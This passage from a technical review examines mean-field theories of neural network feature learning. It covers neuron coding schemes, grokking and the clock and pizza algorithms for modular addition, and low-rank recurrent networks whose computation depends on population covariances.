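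Rubin and colleagues list several limits of their method. Their rules for how a feature in one layer strengthens features in the next are heuristics, which they justify with approximate arguments and a few numerical checks. The method does not yet handle interacting features, as in superposition, and it describes equilibrium but not how training reaches it. The sample-size bound can also become uninformative under the mean-field scaling or at very low noise, when a network can fit its examples without learning the target.

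### How the nonlinearity selects a code

The energy calculation treats one feature at a time, but a classifier has to represent several classes at once, and its neurons can divide them up in different ways. In *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024) define a neuron's code as the set of classes that activate it, so with three classes, a neuron with code 1-1-0 responds to the first two. They derive the posterior of single neurons under the mean-field output scale, letting the width and the number of examples grow together.

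In the simplest task, the inputs are at right angles to one another and the class labels are assigned at random, with half the inputs in the first class and a quarter in each of the other two. The labels follow no pattern that could generalise, so the task shows only how a network stores them. The result depends on the activation function.

A linear network uses an analog code. Every neuron responds to all the classes in proportion to its output weights, which have a Gaussian distribution. The pre-activations follow the stretched Gaussian, which has extra variance along the labels.

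A sigmoidal network, whose activations rise smoothly from 0 to 1, uses a redundant code. Each neuron has one of a small number n of possible sets of output weights:

P(a) = Σ_γ p_γ δ(a − a_γ), with γ running from 1 to n

The symbol δ means that all of a group's probability lies at a single point. Within each group, the pre-activations vary around an average that reflects the group's code, so their distribution is a form of mixture. On the random-label task, the network had large groups with codes 1-1-0, 1-0-1 and 0-1-1, and a small group with 1-1-1.

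A ReLU network uses a sparse code. In a network trained on three classes, one neuron specialised in each class. The other neurons shared a single distribution and carried almost no information about the classes.

The size of the weights helps to explain the difference. Suppose that 10,000 neurons have to produce an average contribution of 1. They could all have an output weight of 1 and an activation of 1, or a single neuron could have an output weight of 100 and an activation of 100. The squares of these numbers add up to 20,000 in both cases, so a prior that penalises squares penalises both about the same. A sigmoidal neuron's activation cannot exceed 1, so a single neuron would need an output weight of 10,000, whose square is 100 million, and the prior therefore strongly favours spreading the contribution across neurons. This explains why ReLU networks can concentrate a feature in one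 neuron and sigmoidal networks cannot, but not why ReLU networks actually do so, since the penalties are also about equal in linear networks, which spread the feature out.

Rubin and colleagues found the same tie in energy when they applied their method to a ReLU network that learns the sign of x_1x_2. One neuron with a large overlap μ has an energy of μ²d + N/μ², and M neurons with an overlap of 1 have an energy of Md + N/M. Both energies have a minimum of √(Nd), up to constants. Trained networks developed the large overlap, and μ grew as (N/d)^(1/4), as the theory predicts for that form.

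In van Meegen and Sompolinsky's experiments, the kernels of all three kinds of network look similar, with one block of similar inputs for each class. A theory that describes only kernels would miss the codes, because rotating the activations hides the codes but leaves the kernel unchanged.

Even a clear code can depend on arbitrary choices of target values. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky kept the target for the correct class at 1 and varied the target for the wrong classes. At 0.1, the sigmoidal network had all six codes that contain one or two classes. At 0.3, the codes 0-1-0 and 0-0-1 had disappeared, and at 0.4, the code 1-0-0 had disappeared too. The code 1-1-1 appeared at 0.5. The labels conveyed the same information throughout, so the set of codes reflects more than the structure of the task.

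The codes also differ in how permanent they are. As noisy training continued, neurons in the last hidden layer kept their codes in both sigmoidal and ReLU networks. In a sigmoidal network with two hidden layers, neurons in the first layer went on switching codes, but the layer as a whole kept the same set of codes, and its pattern of activity looked the same as before once the neurons were reordered. The distribution in such a layer is therefore stable, even though a particular neuron's label soon goes out of date.

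On three digits from MNIST, with 100 training images, all three kinds of code also appeared on new images. On three classes of CIFAR-10, with the same number of training images, the sigmoidal network had a clear code on those images but not on new ones. With all ten classes and 50,000 training images, the code carried over to new images to varying degrees, and accuracy reached only 45%.

These codes may be less common in ordinary networks. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky strengthened the weight decay on the output weights as the dataset grew, which is unusual. They also found the codes in networks trained without noise, so they consider the stronger weight decay crucial.

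### Symmetry breaking and what plain mean-field theory misses

In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring and colleagues (2025) examined when the distribution of neurons departs from the prior. In their main task, a ReLU network with 512 hidden neurons had to learn the product of 4 of its 35 inputs, each of which was +1 or −1. Before learning, the weights favour no input. Learning breaks this symmetry, because the weights on the four relevant inputs grow while the rest stay small.

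Let m be the overlap of the network's output with the target, and J(w) that of a single neuron's activation. Their self-consistency condition has the form

m = (1 − m) g

where g is an average of J(w)² over neurons, divided by a term that depends on the noise and on the neuron's effect on itself. There are 52,360 ways to choose 4 inputs out of 35, so a random neuron's activation has very little overlap with any particular product. As long as the weights follow the prior, g and m are therefore close to zero. As the data increase or the noise falls, m rises abruptly.

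The abruptness may come from how J(w) depends on the weights. While the weights are small, J(w) is roughly proportional to the product of the neuron's four relevant weights, so doubling all four multiplies J(w)² by about 256 but their penalty under the prior by only 4. Alignment therefore has to be strong before its benefit can outweigh the penalty.

Plain mean-field theory predicts the onset of learning fairly well, but after that it substantially underestimates how well the network generalises. The test error of trained networks falls quickly with more examples, much faster than the theory predicts. In the trained network, only 9 of the 512 neurons had developed a strong overlap with the target, and only those 9 had unusually large weights on the four relevant inputs.

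Göring and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to competition between neurons. A neuron that starts out better aligned by chance receives larger updates and aligns further. This reduces the error that drives all the other neurons, which then shrink back under weight decay. The theory replaces this competition with an average field and draws every neuron from the same distribution, so in the theory all neurons move moderately towards the target.

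Averaging is less reliable when only a few neurons specialise. If each of 512 neurons independently had a 9 in 512 chance of specialising, the number that did would typically vary by about 3 from network to network, so the output would vary by about a third. But neurons in a real network can compensate for one another, because each of the nine has a noticeable effect on the error.

The proposed repair keeps the neurons independent but gives each input its own prior variance, which the theory adjusts to the solution. For input j, this variance is

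v_j = (α/d + N⟨w_j²⟩/2) / (α + N/2)

where the average runs over the neurons' distribution and α is a constant much smaller than N. In practice, v_j is close to ⟨w_j²⟩. If the neurons begin to use an input, its variance rises, large weights on it become cheaper, and they use it more. The variances of irrelevant inputs shrink. The method has long been known in Bayesian statistics as automatic relevance determination.

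With this change, the theory closely matched the test error of trained networks over a range of dataset sizes and noise levels. It also reproduced the less obvious effect that moderate noise reduces the number of examples needed. For unlimited data, Göring and colleagues proved that the noise variance at which learning begins scales as 1/√(dk) in the plain theory, where k is the number of relevant inputs, and as 1/√k in the repaired one. In the repaired theory, irrelevant inputs therefore no longer make learning harder, apart from constant factors. The proof assumes that the relevant inputs already have a slight advantage.

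The correction is useful but somewhat artificial. The trained networks had the same fixed prior variance for every input, so the adjustable variances stand in for interactions the theory leaves out. Göring and colleagues say that the feedback describes how their equations settle on a solution and is not a model of training. They tested the approach on two-layer networks and on targets that depend on few inputs or a single direction, where selecting inputs is most helpful. A task that depends a little on every input could require a different correction.

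### Where the accounts differ

All three studies found that ReLU networks tend to represent a feature with a few strongly specialised neurons. They used different tasks and calculations, so the finding is fairly credible for small networks at equilibrium.

They disagree about how to describe those neurons. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky give each specialised neuron its own distribution and treat the rest as alike. Rubin and colleagues also allow neurons to follow different patterns. Göring and colleagues keep one distribution for all neurons and change the prior instead. The plain theory's assumption that all neurons are alike seems weaker than its assumption that they are independent given the field.

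The accounts also differ on how much feature learning improves predictions. In the work of Rubin and colleagues and of Göring and colleagues, it greatly reduces the number of examples needed. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky found a smaller benefit. Their linear networks developed strong codes, but their average prediction was identical to that of a network with random features. Their nonlinear networks did only slightly better on average, and most of the improvement came from trained networks differing less from one another.

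The choice of tasks probably explains much of this. A product of 4 inputs out of 35 is nearly impossible to learn with random features, whereas a frozen network already does well on handwritten digits. A clear code in the neurons is therefore weak evidence that the network generalises because of it. The CIFAR-10 result also shows that the code may disappear on new inputs.

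## Modular addition, from the distribution of neurons to the algorithm

Interpretability researchers and mean-field theorists have both worked out how a network can do modular addition, so their explanations can be compared directly. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and has to output the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For p = 7, the answer to 3 + 5 is 1. Each possible value of a and of b has its own input unit, so nothing in the input indicates that 3 comes between 2 and 4.

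Networks trained on part of the addition table often show grokking. They soon answer all the training pairs correctly, but their accuracy on the remaining pairs stays low for a long time and then rises sharply. The late rise suggests that training has replaced memorised answers with a method for adding.

### Addition by averaging over phases

Suppose that a neuron's weights form waves. Let k be a whole multiple of 2π/p, and let the neuron have the activation

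(cos(ka + u) + cos(kb + v))²

The neuron sends its activation to output c with the weight cos(kc + u + v). The phases u and v shift the waves. Each neuron has its own u and v, each drawn independently from all angles between 0 and 2π.

Multiplying out the square gives

cos²(ka + u) + cos²(kb + v) + cos(k(a + b) + u + v) + cos(k(a − b) + u − v)

Now multiply by the output weight and average over neurons. Only the third term contributes, because every product involving the others still contains a phase that runs around the full circle and averages to zero. The third term leaves

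½ cos(k(a + b − c))

which is largest when c is the right answer. For 3 + 5 with p = 7, the outputs are:

| Output c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frequency, k = 2π/7 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.31 | −0.11 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.11 |
| Sum over all three frequencies | −0.25 | 1.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

A single frequency gives the right answer, but by a small margin. With all three frequencies, the wrong answers all get the same score, because the waves cancel.

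As in the earlier coin-toss example, independent draws are enough. With 1,000 neurons at one frequency, the typical error of the average is about 0.03, well below the margin of 0.19. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Vaintrob also describes the neurons of a learned modular addition network as random draws from one fixed distribution.

This algorithm depends on the output phase being u + v, which is a relation among all three phases. If the output phase were unrelated to u and v, the average output would be zero. The relation cannot be detected from the marginals of the phases, since u, v and u + v are all uniform. It cannot be detected from pairs of phases either, because if u and v are uniform and independent, u + v is independent of each of them.

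When the three frequencies are equally common, the covariances between weights also can't distinguish these neurons from random ones. Any two of a neuron's seven weights for a have a correlation of −1/6 over neurons, and so do any two of seven random Gaussian weights once their average is subtracted.

### Reverse engineering a trained network

Researchers first found the waves by analyzing the inner workings of trained networks. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. They found that it used only a few key frequencies, and that quadratic expressions in sines and cosines of a single frequency described its neurons well. Removing the key frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it.

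Nanda and colleagues then used the algorithm to follow training. They measured the loss with only the key frequencies left in and the loss with those frequencies taken out, and both changed steadily before test accuracy rose. They therefore divided training into memorisation, the formation of the general circuit, and a cleanup in which weight decay removes what the network had memorised. Their analysis explains what one kind of network does after training, but it does not predict the distribution of its neurons.

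### The mean-field equations

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, set out to predict that distribution. Their network has one hidden layer and squares its pre-activations:

f_c(a, b) = Σ_i o_ci (w_i[a] + v_i[b])²

Here w_i[a] is neuron i's weight for the first number, v_i[b] is its weight for the second, and o_ci is its weight to output c. The target is 1 − 1/p at the right answer and −1/p elsewhere. For p = 7 these values are in the ratio 6 to −1, as in the last row of the table above. The loss is the squared error over all p² pairs, and training runs Langevin dynamics with noise strength T until equilibrium. The output weights have a small prior variance s, which puts the network in the mean-field scaling.

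The method, called the adaptive kernel approach, uses the law that produced the four-leaved cloud earlier, with a sum over outputs:

P(w, v) ∝ P_0(w, v) · exp( (s/2T²) Σ_c [ Σ_ab Δ_c(a, b) (w[a] + v[b])² ]² )

where Δ_c is the error at output c. Self-consistency requires neurons drawn from this law to produce the layer's kernel, and kernel regression with that kernel to leave the error Δ.

The symmetries of addition make these equations solvable. Shifting a or b by a constant shifts the answer by the same constant, so it is natural to write the weights as waves. Multiplying a, b and the answer by the same non-zero number also preserves the task, and when p is prime, this can turn any frequency into any other. The error is therefore the target times a single number r, the fraction of it that the network has not yet learned.

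Let A and B be the sizes of the waves with frequency k in a neuron's weights for a and b. Their probability is proportional to e^(−E), with

E = p [ ½(A² + B²) − g r² A²B² + (γ/6)(A⁶ + B⁶) ], where g = 2sp²/T²

The first term comes from the prior. The second makes neurons that reduce the error more likely. It contains the product A²B², so a wave is useful only if the weights for both numbers have the same frequency. The phases do not appear in E, so they are uniform and independent of each other, as the example above assumed. A neuron's average weight to output c is proportional to the overlap between its activation and the error at c. This overlap is a multiple of cos(kc + u + v), so the output phase is u + v.

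The last term of E is an extra form of weight decay. Without it, the sum of the probabilities would diverge, as it did earlier with the nonlinearity z². Rubin and colleagues chose a form of this term that keeps the frequencies separate. They report qualitatively similar results with a more natural penalty on individual weights, though under a further approximation.

### An abrupt transition

To find the most probable waves, set A² = B² = x, which gives

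E/p = x − g r² x² + (γ/3) x³

This always has a minimum at x = 0. A second minimum appears when g r² is large enough, and the two are equally deep at g r² = 2√(γ/3), where the second is at x = √(3/γ), far from zero. So the probable size of a wave jumps instead of growing gradually as the magnet's average spin did. Physicists call this a first-order transition, and boiling is a familiar example.

The solution has three phases, depending on the noise:

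1. At high noise, all neurons stay near x = 0 and their weights are Gaussian.
2. At intermediate noise, both minima matter. Some neurons have a strong wave at a given frequency and the rest do not, so the distribution is a mixture of Gaussians.
3. At low noise, only the second minimum matters, and all neurons have strong waves.

In the first phase the network can hardly generalise. Its kernel gives equal strength to all (p − 1)² products of a wave in a and a wave in b. For p = 401 there are 160,000 such products, and the target uses only 400. Learning the target therefore takes a number of examples comparable to the size of the whole addition table. *Why Do You Grok?* proves a related result for gradient descent, that a network whose kernel has barely changed needs at least a constant fraction of all pairs.

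The mixture strengthens the kernel for the target relative to other functions. Suppose that a fraction q of neurons have a strong wave at each frequency, independently for different frequencies. The kernel's strength is then proportional to q for products of two waves with the same frequency, which are needed for the target, and to q² for products of two waves with different frequencies. At q = 0.01, the kernel is 100 times stronger for the same-frequency products than for the others. This advantage would disappear in the third phase, where q = 1 and every neuron has a strong wave at every frequency.

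The mixed phase lasts over a range of noise levels because, once some neurons develop strong waves, r falls and makes strong waves less favourable for the others. Rubin and colleagues compare this with compressing water vapour, where droplets form and relieve the pressure that caused them. The two minima stay equally deep, so g r² stays constant, and r falls in proportion to T.

For p = 401, N = 1,000 and γ = 0.0001, the condition for equal depth gives a transition at T ≈ 0.236. In the paper's numerical solution, the mixed phase starts at about T = 0.227 and ends at about T = 0.175, and r falls from 1 to 0.7 over that range. Proportionality gives r = 0.74 at T = 0.175, close to the numerical value of 0.7.

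The end point is less trustworthy because the appendix appears to drop a factor of 4p². For random weights, the kernel given there contains the target with strength 4Ns, but the formula used in the numerical solution gives Ns/p². Restoring the factor does not change where the transition starts, but much less than one neuron in 1,000 would then need a strong wave at each frequency to bring r down to 0.74. The mixed phase would continue to much lower noise, and averaging over neurons would be a doubtful approximation at this width.

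### How far experiments confirm the theory

Dmitry and Lauren call this a complete explanation of the modular addition network, "experimentally verified to extremely high precision", and say that it predicts the fraction of the data at which generalisation begins. For modular addition, the paper supports neither the claim of verification nor the claim about the data fraction. It reports no trained modular addition networks, and compares its solution only in words with earlier work by Andrey Gromov, who had found the same cosine weights in this architecture. Its theory uses the whole addition table, so no pairs are unseen, and the transition comes from changing the noise, not the fraction of the data.

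The experiments with trained networks in the same paper use a second task, whose target is z − 0.3(z³ − 3z), where z is the input along one direction. The network had 700 neurons, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. The theory's critical value corresponds to a noise level of T ≈ 0.18, and ensembles of 200 networks began to learn the cubic part of the target at about that level. The change was sharper in larger networks, as expected. But the noise levels tested were 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3, so the experiment locates the transition only to within about 0.05. The distribution of weights along z also agreed well with the theory before the transition, and agreed better in larger networks.

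In a further experiment, Rubin and colleagues trained networks on only 600 examples and reduced the width from 2,800 to 700. Extra peaks appeared in the distribution of weights, and the narrowest networks showed a sudden, delayed fall in test loss. A phase transition is therefore a plausible cause of grokking on the cubic task, but it is still a conjecture that modular addition networks grok for the same reason.

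### How gradient descent produces the waves

The equilibrium theory does not describe how the waves form during training. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied this in a network of 512 ReLU neurons with p = 23, trained with an ordinary optimiser and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Each neuron uses the same weights for both numbers, so its two input phases are equal.

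After training on the full table, each neuron had a single frequency, and its output phase was twice its input phase. This is the relation from the phase-averaging example with u = v. The neurons covered all 11 frequencies, and within each frequency the phases were spread evenly around the circle. The waves had about the same amplitude in all neurons.

These findings agree with the mean-field picture on the phases but differ on the frequencies. In the solution by Rubin and colleagues the frequencies are independent, so one neuron can carry several. He and colleagues explain the single frequency by competition within each neuron. For a simplified network that squares its pre-activations and starts from small weights, the waves at each frequency follow

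dα/dt ≈ 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt ≈ pα² cos D

where α and β are the sizes of the input and output waves, and D is twice the input phase minus the output phase. Training also pushes D towards zero. Because growth speeds up as the waves get larger, a small initial advantage becomes decisive. Suppose that two frequencies both start with D = 0 and α = √2·β, but one is 10% larger. By the time the larger has grown 100-fold, the smaller has grown only tenfold. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, because the random starting weights decide which frequency wins.

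The neurons barely affect one another at this stage because the outputs are still close to zero. The error is therefore almost the same as before training, and each neuron responds to it separately. This is the mean-field assumption in its simplest form, where the field has not yet changed. He et al. prove that in the limit of many neurons, phases that start out uniform stay uniform while the output phase becomes twice the input phase.

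Trained on 75% of the table with strong weight decay, the network grokked. It first memorised the training pairs while all the frequencies in each neuron grew, and test accuracy fell from about 5% to zero. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies, and the test loss dropped sharply. From about step 10,000, weight decay slowly brought the test accuracy close to 100%. Nanda and colleagues found a similar order of events. The changes inside the network are more gradual than the accuracy suggests.

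### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) distinguishes two algorithms that networks can use to add with waves. Both begin by placing a and b on a circle at angles ka and kb.

The clock algorithm adds the angles ka and kb, like turning the hand of a clock by one amount and then another. This requires multiplying their sines and cosines, as in cos(ka)cos(kb) − sin(ka)sin(kb) = cos(k(a + b)). The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the points at these angles on the circle. The midpoint lies at angle k(a + b)/2 or half a turn from it, and an absolute value removes this ambiguity. Its distance from the centre is |cos(k(a − b)/2)|, so the signal nearly vanishes when the two points lie on opposite sides of the circle.

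The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two points, so moving either point slightly has the same effect on the output. In the clock algorithm, the effects generally differ. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's settings or starting weights could lead to either algorithm, or to several copies running in parallel.

Vaintrob's posts are inconsistent about which algorithm the mean-field network uses. A footnote in the introduction by Dmitry and Lauren says that it uses a different algorithm from the network of Nanda and colleagues, while the later post, *generalization and infinite width*, says that both use the clock. The equations support the later post. When the phases for a and b are independent, the output is ½cos(k(a + b − c)), whose amplitude does not depend on a − b, and the square supplies the product cos(ka + u)cos(kb + v). Zhong and colleagues also say that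 the network of Nanda and colleagues uses the clock.

The footnote is right that a small modification turns one into the other. If the two numbers share their weights, then u = v, and averaging over the remaining phase gives

cos²(k(a − b)/2) · cos(k(a + b − c))

This has the same weakness as the pizza algorithm. For 3 + 5 with p = 7, the sum over the three frequencies is 1.25 at the right answer, 0.375 at the outputs 6 and 3 (the remainders of 3 + 3 and 5 + 5), and −0.5 at the other outputs. He et al. derive the same false peaks at 2a and 2b for their network. So the choice between separate and shared weights determines the algorithm here, and networks trained by gradient descent do not all use the clock algorithm.

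A later paper, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one mechanism, with pizza-like neurons in the first layer and clock-like products in later layers. McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, likewise propose a single abstract algorithm for simple networks and transformers. The phase calculation fits this view, since both versions come from the same formula. But their outputs differ measurably, so an explanation of a particular network still has to specify which version that network uses.

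### Would the theory have found the algorithm?

Dmitry and Lauren claim that a mean-field analysis would have supplied Nanda and colleagues' interpretation "for free" if it had never been published. This is largely true for this simplified network. Without assuming a trigonometric algorithm, we can derive the waves, the shared frequency and the uniform phases from the task, the prior and the single-neuron law. Deriving the output phase takes one more line.

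However, several choices made the derivation easier. The squared activation provides the multiplication that the clock requires, and the added weight decay keeps the frequencies separate. The full table and a prime p give the equations enough symmetry to reduce thousands of unknown errors to one number, r. Rubin and colleagues also already knew the algorithm, since they cite Nanda and colleagues and took their network from Gromov. The paper therefore shows that the theory can explain a known algorithm, but it is weaker evidence that the theory can discover one.

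Symmetry is the hardest part of this method to carry over to other tasks. Here we can identify the features from symmetry before solving for the neurons, because waves are the patterns that keep their form when a and b shift. Next-word prediction has no known comparable symmetry, so a mean-field theory of a language model would have to find its features another way.

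## Recurrent networks whose computation is set by covariances of connection weights

In some recurrent networks, a few covariances between connection weights determine the whole computation. The modular addition network differs because it relies on a relation among three phases that such covariances do not capture. Neurons in a recurrent network send their activations back to one another, so the activity can change over time even when the input does not. Neuroscientists train recurrent networks on the tasks they give to laboratory animals, then examine the networks' internal workings to form hypotheses about how a brain might solve the same tasks.

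### One variable for the whole network

Let J_ij be the weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. The pre-activations follow

dh_i/dt = −h_i + Σ_j J_ij σ(h_j)

where the unit of time is the time a neuron takes to respond. The first term makes a neuron's pre-activation decay, and the second adds what it receives from the others.

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, studied networks whose connections consist of a random part and a structured part. The simplest structured part is

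J_ij = m_i n_j / N

Here n_j sets how much neuron j contributes to a shared signal, and m_i sets how strongly neuron i responds to that signal. A network of 1,000 neurons has a million connections, but these 2,000 numbers determine all of them. The connection matrix has rank one because every row is a multiple of the list of n_j values.

Leave out the random part for now. Each neuron then receives the same sum, (1/N) Σ_j n_j σ(h_j), multiplied by its own m_i. Any pattern of activity that is not proportional to m receives no support and decays, so after a short time h_i = κm_i, with one number κ for the whole network. Putting this back into the equation and dividing by m_i gives

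dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σ_j n_j σ(κm_j)

So κ is the field in this network, and the equation is exact for any number of neurons.

In a large network, the sum becomes an average over neurons. Suppose that m and n are jointly Gaussian over neurons, with mean zero and covariance c. We can split n into a part proportional to m and a part independent of m, and the independent part contributes nothing to the average. For a Gaussian m, the average of m·σ(κm) is κ times the variance of m times the average slope of σ, which we call G. The result is

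dκ/dt = −κ + cGκ

The covariance c therefore sets the strength of the feedback. As in the linear feedforward network solved earlier, the marginals do not determine c. Shuffling the n_j among the neurons would remove the feedback without changing the marginals.

### A one-bit memory

For a worked example, take the S-shaped nonlinearity σ(z) = erf(√π·z/2), which runs from −1 to 1 and has slope 1 at zero. If the pre-activations have a Gaussian distribution over neurons with mean zero and variance D, the average slope is

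G = 1/√(1 + πD/2)

Let m have variance 1 and let c = 2. Then D = κ². Near κ = 0 the slope is 1, so the feedback is twice as strong as the decay and any small activity grows. As it grows, more neurons reach the flat ends of σ, which lowers G. Growth stops when 2G = 1, which requires 1 + πD/2 = 4. This gives D = 6/π ≈ 1.91 and κ ≈ ±1.38.

| κ | Average slope G | Feedback 2Gκ | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
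| 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.20 | grows |
| 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.85 | grows |
| 1.38 | 0.50 | 1.38 | stays the same |
| 2.00 | 0.37 | 1.48 | shrinks |

The network stays in whichever of the two states it reaches, so it can store one bit. The covariance plays the same role as b in the magnet, and in both systems the two states appear when this number exceeds 1. But the neurons differ from one another much more than the spins do, because each has its own pre-activation κm_i.

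A memory also needs a way to change what it stores. Give each neuron an external input vI_i, where the I_i have variance 1 and are independent of m, and let n_i = 2m_i + I_i. The covariance of n with m is still 2, and its covariance with I is 1. The equation becomes

dκ/dt = −κ + (2κ + v)G, with D = κ² + v²

If the network starts in the negative state, κ can still settle at a negative value under a steady input of v = 0.3. Above about v = 0.40 no negative steady state remains, so an input of 0.5 drives κ to a positive value, and it stays near +1.38 after the input ends. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic describe the same effect for the tanh nonlinearity, where a strong enough input in the direction of n removes one of the two states.

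The random part of the connections weakens the memory. If the random weights have variance g²/N and are unrelated to m and n, they add g² times the average of σ² to D but contribute no feedback. In a steady state D must still be 6/π, so κ must be smaller. At g = 1, for example, the two states move from κ = ±1.38 to ±1.17. When the random part is much stronger than the structure, Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic find that κ falls to zero and the activity becomes chaotic. Below that point, a single covariance determines what the network stores, and almost all the detail in the weight matrix can be noise with no function.

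### The limits of a single population

A network can have several collective variables, one κ for each pair of lists m and n. With R pairs, the connection matrix is the sum of R terms of the form m_i n_j / N and has rank R. In *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020) worked out what such networks can do when the neurons' numbers come from one Gaussian or from a mixture of several. They call each Gaussian in the mixture a population, which is a statistical version of the jobs described earlier.

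Adding variables does not help much if there is only one population. When the population's means are zero, the same slope G multiplies every covariance. Suppose a network has two variables that do not affect each other, with covariances of 2 and 1.5. The second could rest at a non-zero value if G fell to 2/3. But the first would then have a feedback of 2 × 2/3 = 1.33, so any small disturbance in it would grow and lower G further, and the second variable would decay. Only the variable with the strongest feedback can stay at a non-zero value, and Beiran and colleagues conclude that a single population has at most one pair of stable states, whatever its rank.

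With several populations, the effective coupling between two variables is

Σ_p α_p c_p G_p

where α_p is the share of neurons in population p, c_p is the relevant covariance within it, and G_p is its average slope. Each population receives different inputs and so has its own slope. An input can therefore weaken the connections that run through one population and leave the others alone. Neuroscientists call the slope a neuron's gain, and this mechanism gain modulation.

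Beiran and colleagues prove that with enough populations, a network of rank R can approximate any reasonably well-behaved dynamical system with R variables over a limited range. In their proof, each population acts like a single neuron in a feedforward network with one hidden layer. The theorem does not limit how many populations this takes. The statistics are useful for explaining a network only if a few populations are enough, because a description with nearly as many populations as neurons is no simpler than the weights themselves.

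### How a cue switches connections

A task that monkeys perform shows why populations matter. The monkey sees a cloud of coloured, moving dots and must judge either their colour or their motion, depending on a cue. A network for this task receives two signals, A and B, and must report the sign of the one the cue selects.

Suppose half the neurons belong to population 1, where n has covariance 1 with the input weights for A and 0 with those for B. In population 2, the covariances are swapped. The cue for A sends no input to population 1, but it sends population 2 a strong input that varies across neurons with mean zero and variance 64. This pushes the activity of most neurons in population 2 close to +1 or −1. The population's average slope is then only 0.10, so it hardly responds to other inputs.

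While κ and the signals are small, population 1 keeps a slope near 1, so signal A reaches κ with a strength of ½ × 1 = 0.50 and signal B with a strength of ½ × 0.10 = 0.05. The cue for B acts on population 1 instead and swaps the two strengths. The cue thus determines which signal affects κ more, without changing any connections.

Suppose all the neurons are instead drawn from a single Gaussian with the same overall means and covariances. The covariance of n with each signal's weights is 0.5, and the variance of each cue's weights is 32. Either cue gives the whole network a slope of 0.14, so both signals reach κ with a strength of 0.07 in both contexts. Each cue weakens A and B equally, so it cannot favour either. If the two signals are similar in strength and have independent signs, the network is right whenever the signs agree and half the time when they disagree, or on 75% of trials overall.

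Both networks have the same covariances over all neurons, but only one can do the task. The covariances within each population contain the missing information, much as the covariances within each class did for the product x_1x_2.

### The redrawing test

In *Disentangling the roles of dimensionality and cell populations in neural computations*, Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues used this theory to test which properties of trained networks matter for their computation. For each of several tasks, they trained networks of increasing rank to find the lowest rank that could perform the task. Each neuron in a trained network can then be represented as a point whose coordinates are its values of m and n and its input and output weights. For the two-signal task at rank one, each neuron has seven coordinates.

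They fitted a Gaussian, or a mixture of Gaussians, to this cloud of points. Then they replaced each neuron's trained weights with a random sample from the fitted distribution and measured how well the new network performed. If it does as well as the original, the fitted statistics contain everything about the weights that matters for the task.

The tasks are standard ones in neuroscience. In perceptual decision-making, the network judges the direction of a noisy signal, and in the multi-sensory version, two signals bear on the same decision. Parametric working memory requires it to compare two stimuli that are separated by a delay. In delayed match-to-sample, it must indicate whether two such stimuli belong to the same category. Dubreuil and colleagues found these minimum requirements:

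| Task | Rank | Populations |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual decision-making | 1 | 1 |
| Multi-sensory decision-making | 1 | 1 |
| Parametric working memory | 2 | 1 |
| Context-dependent decision-making, two contexts | 1 | 2 |
| Context-dependent decision-making, n contexts | 1 | n |
| Delayed match-to-sample | 2 | 2 |
| Delayed non-match-to-sample | 2 | 2 |

The full study appeared in 2022. In a commentary on it, *Linking task structure and neural network dynamics*, Márton, Zhou and Rajan report that networks with connection weights redrawn from a single Gaussian did worse than the originals on only two of the study's five tasks, context-dependent decision-making and match-to-sample.

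The rank is the number of quantities the network has to track. Working memory needs two, because the network has to hold the first stimulus and compare it with the second. The network needs additional populations when the same input must have different effects at different times. In match-to-sample, for example, the correct answer is the product of the two stimuli if the two categories are coded as +1 and −1. In the trained network for this task, one of the stimuli changes the gain of one population, which changes how the two collective variables act on each other.

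Populations can be hard to see in recordings of activity. Dubreuil and colleagues note that neurons grouped by their connections do not always fall into the same groups by their responses, but that silencing one population at a time reveals the populations. In the example above, silencing population 1 would remove the response to A when A matters and do little harm when B matters.

A later study of the auditory cortex, *Early selection of task-relevant features through population gating*, used the same test on a related task with three possible responses. The networks' input and output weights were random and fixed, and training changed only the recurrent connections and the inputs from the cue. The comparison of trained and redrawn networks again suggested a non-random population structure, which let the cue select the relevant sound.

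### How much redrawing proves

Success in this test is good evidence that the statistics are sufficient, because the test measures performance on the task rather than how closely a distribution fits the weights, and every draw gives a network with entirely different weights. For simple decisions and working memory, the means and covariances of the trained weights are evidently enough.

The test also depends on how precise a computation has to be. In a redrawn version of the memory network with 512 neurons, the covariance of m and n would typically miss its target of 2 by about 0.13. The stable states would then lie around ±1.3 to ±1.5, and the network would still work. A network that adds up evidence over time is more sensitive to such errors because it needs a feedback very close to 1. If the feedback is 0.9, κ loses most of its value within about ten response times, so a network this small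 might fail on long trials even if its weights were drawn with the right statistics.

The match-to-sample result is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers trained the fitted distribution further before drawing the final networks from it. The result shows that two populations can do the task, but not that the original fit captured everything the trained network relied on.

A failed redrawing is harder to interpret because a different single Gaussian might have worked. To test this possibility for the two-signal task, Dubreuil and colleagues trained networks of higher rank, fitted one Gaussian to each, and trained that distribution further. The resulting networks still did not perform the task well enough. This result and the argument about a shared slope make a fairly strong case that the task needs more than one population.

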